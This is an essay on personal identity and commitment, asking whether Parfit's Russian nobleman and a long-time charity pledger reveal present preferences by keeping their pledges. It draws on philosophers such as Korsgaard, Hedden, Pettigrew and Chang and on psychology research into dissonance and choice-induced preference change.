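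A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit vast estates. He plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age he has become cynical, and he asks her to revoke the document.

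Someone who has been made a promise can usually release the person who made it. But if a smoker makes you promise not to give him cigarettes, his begging does not release you, because addiction clouds his judgement. The husband's judgement is clear, so his wife can think she is still bound only if she made her promise to somebody else, the young man she married. Parfit finds her view reasonable. He thinks that a person's identity over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker, like the connections between medieval and modern England. Where they are weak, we can speak of an earlier and a later self.

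The same idea weakens promises. If Ana at forty has little in common with the woman who made the pledge, Parfit thinks it more plausible that the pledge no longer binds her. Promising on behalf of all her later selves would not have prevented this, since she can plausibly bind only her present self. If she keeps paying, she is like a daughter who honours a promise her dead mother made. Her payments are evidence that she respects her earlier self's preference, but not that she shares it.

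Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the story is inconsistent. If one self cannot bind another, the young man had no right to sign away land that his later self would inherit. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so her promise may have lapsed, and perhaps her marriage vows as well. The husband has also kept many of his memories and traits, which should give him at least some power to release her from the promise.

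Whoever is right about the wife's duty, if she refuses and the peasants get the land, it is fairly clear that an observer can infer that the young man wanted them to have it, that his wife is loyal to the young man, and that the man who later owned the land wanted to keep it.

Howdle (2022), in *Bill Gates and the Ethics of Personal Pledges*, compares the nobleman with Gates, who had just publicly promised to give away virtually all his wealth. Howdle thinks the publicity puts pressure on Gates's later self, as the wife does on the nobleman's. But Gates can still back out if he is willing to be embarrassed, so his later gifts are some evidence of what he wants when he makes them.

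### One life or many moments

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Christine Korsgaard replies to Parfit that people have a practical reason to regard themselves as one agent over time. Ana has one body to act with, and most of what matters to her, such as a career or a friendship, takes years. To choose anything as part of a plan, she must already identify with the woman who will carry out the rest. Korsgaard therefore doubts that we can make clear sense of a self that exists only in the present.

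In a later book, *Self-Constitution* (2009), she says the nobleman is at war with himself. He expects to have different values, not to become irrational, yet he treats his future reasons as obstacles to get around.

On this view, Ana's tenth year of payments is one stage of something a single agent is doing, rather than the expression of a separate present preference or of deference to somebody in the past. We would not ask whether a pianist playing the last bar of a sonata wants to play it now or is respecting the wishes of the person who began it. But this holds only while Ana still identifies with the plan. If she now thinks it pointless and pays only because she cannot get out of it, the payments reflect her younger self's wishes and are no better evidence of her present ones than the nobleman's document is of his.

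Michael Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, doubts that binding a later self is always a failure of unity. Even a supremely virtuous woman could have good evidence that she will lose her moral sense, and she might have a duty to limit the damage. For example, someone who expects a brain disease to make her callous could sensibly put her charity money out of her own reach. Any later giving from that money would be evidence only of her earlier foresight.

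Brian Hedden takes the opposite extreme in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). He thinks that, for judging whether someone is rational, the relation between Ana today and Ana ten years ago is not importantly different from the relation between two people. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, Lenman describes the book's two central claims. The first is that all requirements of rationality concern how a person is at a single time. The second is that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

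In Hedden's version of the nobleman case, a man can commit $50,000 to left-wing causes at 20 and will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes at 60. The two gifts would cancel out, so at both ages he would rather make neither than both. But at 20 he prefers to give to the left whatever he does later, and at 60 he prefers to give to the right whatever he did earlier. If he cannot control his later self, he may waste $100,000 without making an irrational decision at either age, just as two political opponents might.

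If Hedden is right and Ana is rational, something she wants now must explain why she keeps paying, but it need not be fewer deaths from malaria. Ryan Doody, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, suggests that people want to be able to tell a flattering but believable story about themselves. Dropping her pledge would spoil Ana's story. Her wish to preserve it is a present preference, but also a kind of image concern.

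Abelard Podgorski has objected that reasoning takes time and can go well or badly, so some requirements of rationality must apply over time rather than at single moments. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that any requirements on processes of reasoning would derive from more basic requirements on single moments.

For an observer, Parfit's and Hedden's views differ less than they seem to. If Ana is free to stop and pays out of respect for her earlier self, that respect is one of her present motives. They could agree about why she pays and still disagree about whether her earlier self has any special claim on her.

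### Learning and wanting differently

Howdle points out that the older husband remembers why he made his pledge and presumably knows much that he didn't know then. If he has learned that small farms in his district always fail, he may want the peasants to prosper as much as ever but no longer think that the land would help them.

David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli distinguish such cases from changes in a person's fundamental preferences, on which her other preferences rest. Their book, *Preference Change* (2023), uses the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, in which a person assigns a value to each possible result of an act and weights that value by the result's probability. The table applies this theory to Ana with invented numbers. The values already account for what she gives up by paying, and keeping the money has a value of zero.

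| | Chance that the nets work | Value of paying if they work | Value of paying if they don't | Expected value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When she pledges | 80% | 10 | −5 | 7 |
| After she reads a damning report | 20% | 10 | −5 | −2 |
| After she stops caring much about malaria | 80% | −2 | −5 | −2.6 |

Ana would have reason to cancel after either change, but her fundamental preferences change only in the last row. An observer could tell which change had occurred by showing her convincing evidence that another charity's nets work. She would start giving again if a bad report had put her off, but not if she had stopped caring.

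Strohmaier and Messerli reject the view that fundamental preferences never change and people only gain information. The view is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that Ana has learned something, such as how dull giving is. They also describe people forming a preference where they had none, which is neither learning nor a reversal. For example, someone who has never compared malaria with school meals may have no ranking of the two, and may acquire one if a pledge makes her choose between them.

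Other changes are harder to classify. One resident of the San Francisco Bay Area worried that seeing extreme inequality every day was making it less upsetting. The feeling had faded without the person learning or deciding that inequality was harmless, though the worry suggests that some of the old concern remained.

### Giving past and future values a vote

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a compromise for people who know that their values shift. A person should value each option by a weighted sum of how her past, present and future selves value it:

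V = a × (past value) + b × (present value) + c × (future value)

Suppose that Ana, at forty, is deciding whether to keep paying. On a scale from 0 to 10, her younger self would have rated continuing 10 and stopping 0. She now rates continuing 3 and stopping 5, and she expects to rate them 4 and 5 at fifty. If she weights her past, present and future ratings by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, continuing scores 2 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 4.6 and stopping scores 0 + 3 + 1 = 4, so she should continue. If she moves half of the past weight to the present, continuing falls to 3.9 and stopping rises to 4.5, so she should stop.

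Pettigrew does not think rationality alone fixes the weights. His method also requires a common scale for the selves, because Ana's 10 at thirty and her 5 at forty must be in the same units.

Many people will doubt that past desires should count at all. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gives the example of a man who, when young, wanted most of all to be a poet. If he has completely lost that desire, it seems odd to say that it still gives him a reason to write poems. A pledge seems different, perhaps because other people rely on it, but they rely on Ana's promise rather than her past desires.

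If Ana follows Pettigrew's method with the original weights, she keeps paying even though her present values favour stopping. Paying then comes first in her total ranking, but an observer could easily mistake the influence of her past values for a wish she still has.

### Caring takes time

So far, Ana's record has served as evidence of a state of mind that could have existed without it. Harry Frankfurt's *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) suggests a closer connection between the two. A desire doesn't have to last, so a person can want an ice cream for ten seconds. But someone who cares about a thing guides her conduct by it, which she can't do unless her concern lasts for some time. A person who cared about malaria for a single moment would be indistinguishable from someone acting on impulse.

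Caring also makes a person vulnerable, because she loses when what she cares about suffers and gains when it does well. On this account, years of attention to malaria would be part of Ana's caring, much as years of visits and phone calls are part of a friendship. Someone who observed that attention would be seeing some of the caring itself as well as its effects.

However, what Ana cares about has to guide her conduct. If she never thinks about her standing order, the payments stay steady, but what she cares about isn't guiding them. If she reads the reports, worries when resistance to insecticide spreads and rearranges her budget to keep giving, she is doing what Frankfurt describes. But she could care just as steadily about her own reliability.

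Breaking a plan is sometimes better evidence of what a person cares about than keeping it. Garnett discusses Frankfurt's example of a mother who concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption. She then cannot bring herself to sign the papers, though she has not changed her mind about the reasons. An observer who looked only for kept resolutions would miss what mattered most to her.

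### Commitments that create reasons

Frankfurt thought that deciding to care about something does not guarantee that you will care about it. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, gives the will more power. In her example, you probably have no reason to give Harry the $50 he needs for a Broadway ticket if he is the barista who makes your coffee. If he is a partner to whom you have committed yourself, you may have a reason to buy him the ticket, and even to give him a kidney. Chang argues that committing yourself to him involves willing his interests to be reasons for you, and that under the right conditions this willing makes them reasons.

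Unlike a promise, this kind of commitment doesn't need someone to receive it. A person can make one alone in her living room, and may not even do so consciously. It can be rational either to make such a commitment or not to. Chang mostly discusses love, but she means her account to cover projects such as writing a book or saving the whales.

Suppose that before her pledge Ana had about equally good reasons to fight malaria and tuberculosis. If she then committed herself, in Chang's sense, to fighting malaria, she has had an extra reason to fight it ever since. The pledge could not have revealed an earlier preference between the two causes, because she had none.

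Her new preference comes from her own will, but it may still be a preference about the world.

Chang argues in related work that people can create a reason by willing it only where their other reasons leave the choice open, so this is not as easy as it may seem. Observers face a different problem because they cannot see someone else make such a commitment. Chang remarks that a promise to love and cherish someone rings hollow without an inner commitment, although it binds the promisor just as much. Ana's pledge to the charity could also lack that inner commitment.

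A man who took Giving What We Can's pledge at 21 has described a less philosophical version of this idea. He had worried that pledging was unfair to his future self. If they were the same person, he should take that self's preferences into account, and if they were different people, he had no more right to bind that self than to force a stranger to pledge. He pledged anyway because he expected to have no regrets. He saw pledging as choosing which of his possible future selves would come to exist, rather than binding one of them. Six years later he had no regrets, and thought that without the pledge, helping people would very likely not have been his main goal.

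He may be right, but he could not observe the life in which he didn't pledge. He granted that he might have filled in some of his reasons afterwards, and that the contented pledgers he knew might not be typical. Many members stop recording gifts, so a pledge does not turn everyone into a committed donor. On his account, a lack of regret is also weak evidence that the pledge was a good choice. He suspected that if he had not pledged, he would not have regretted that either, because he would have become someone with different preferences.

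### Acting first and wanting afterwards

Psychologists have tested whether actions change attitudes. In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. The researchers then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 later rated the tasks 1.35 on average, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 and −0.45 for students who had not been asked to say anything.

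Festinger and Carlsmith explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together. A student paid $20 could explain his lie by the money, but one paid $1 could not, so he came to think the tasks had not been so bad. By the same logic, Ana might come to value her cause more because she has voluntarily given up so much for it.

A large replication casts doubt on this explanation. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays. Some argued for a policy they opposed, after the researchers either stressed that they could refuse or just told them to write. If dissonance were at work, those who felt free to refuse should have changed their attitudes more, but the researchers found no significant difference. People who had argued for the policy did end up more favourable to it than people who had written about something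 neutral, perhaps because they had persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. If so, explaining her pledge to friends may have changed Ana's attitudes more than freely choosing to make it.

Another line of research began in 1956, when Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. The women tended to rate the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. For decades psychologists took this as proof that choosing changes preferences.

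Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) showed that the same result can appear when preferences don't change. Suppose Ana's true liking for two charities is 6 and 4, but on a distracted day she rates both at 5. She then chooses the one she really likes more, and later rates both accurately. The gap between her ratings has grown by two points only because her first ratings were wrong, and her choice revealed a preference she already had.

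Researchers can allow for this by having some participants rate everything twice before they choose. The choice can't have caused any widening of the gap in that group, so researchers count only the additional widening among people who choose between the two ratings. Hagai Enisman and colleagues (2021) combined 43 studies that used such controls and still found that choosing changed preferences by about 0.4 standard deviations, so a choice can alter a preference as well as reveal it. These were mostly small choices between similar things, and the effect may not be the same size for a decision about a tenth of one's income.

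### What "reveals" can still mean

Ana's preference may have grown out of the commitment she has kept for ten years, rather than coming first and producing her conduct, as the word "reveal" suggests. Suppose she signed up because a colleague asked her to, then began reading about malaria and gradually came to care about the deaths. Her recent payments could be good evidence that she wants fewer people to die, even though her pledge was evidence only that she found it hard to say no to a colleague. Her concern is just as real if it came from the pledge, and she might switch to a better charity, or keep giving in secret, as readily as someone who had always cared.

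Now suppose that another woman, Beth, pledged because malaria horrified her. The horror faded years ago, and she now pays out of loyalty to the person she used to be. Her bank statements match Ana's exactly. An observer who concluded from them that both women had cared about malaria for ten years would be wrong about both. Finding out when each woman cared would require evidence from particular years, such as old letters or what she did when a payment failed.
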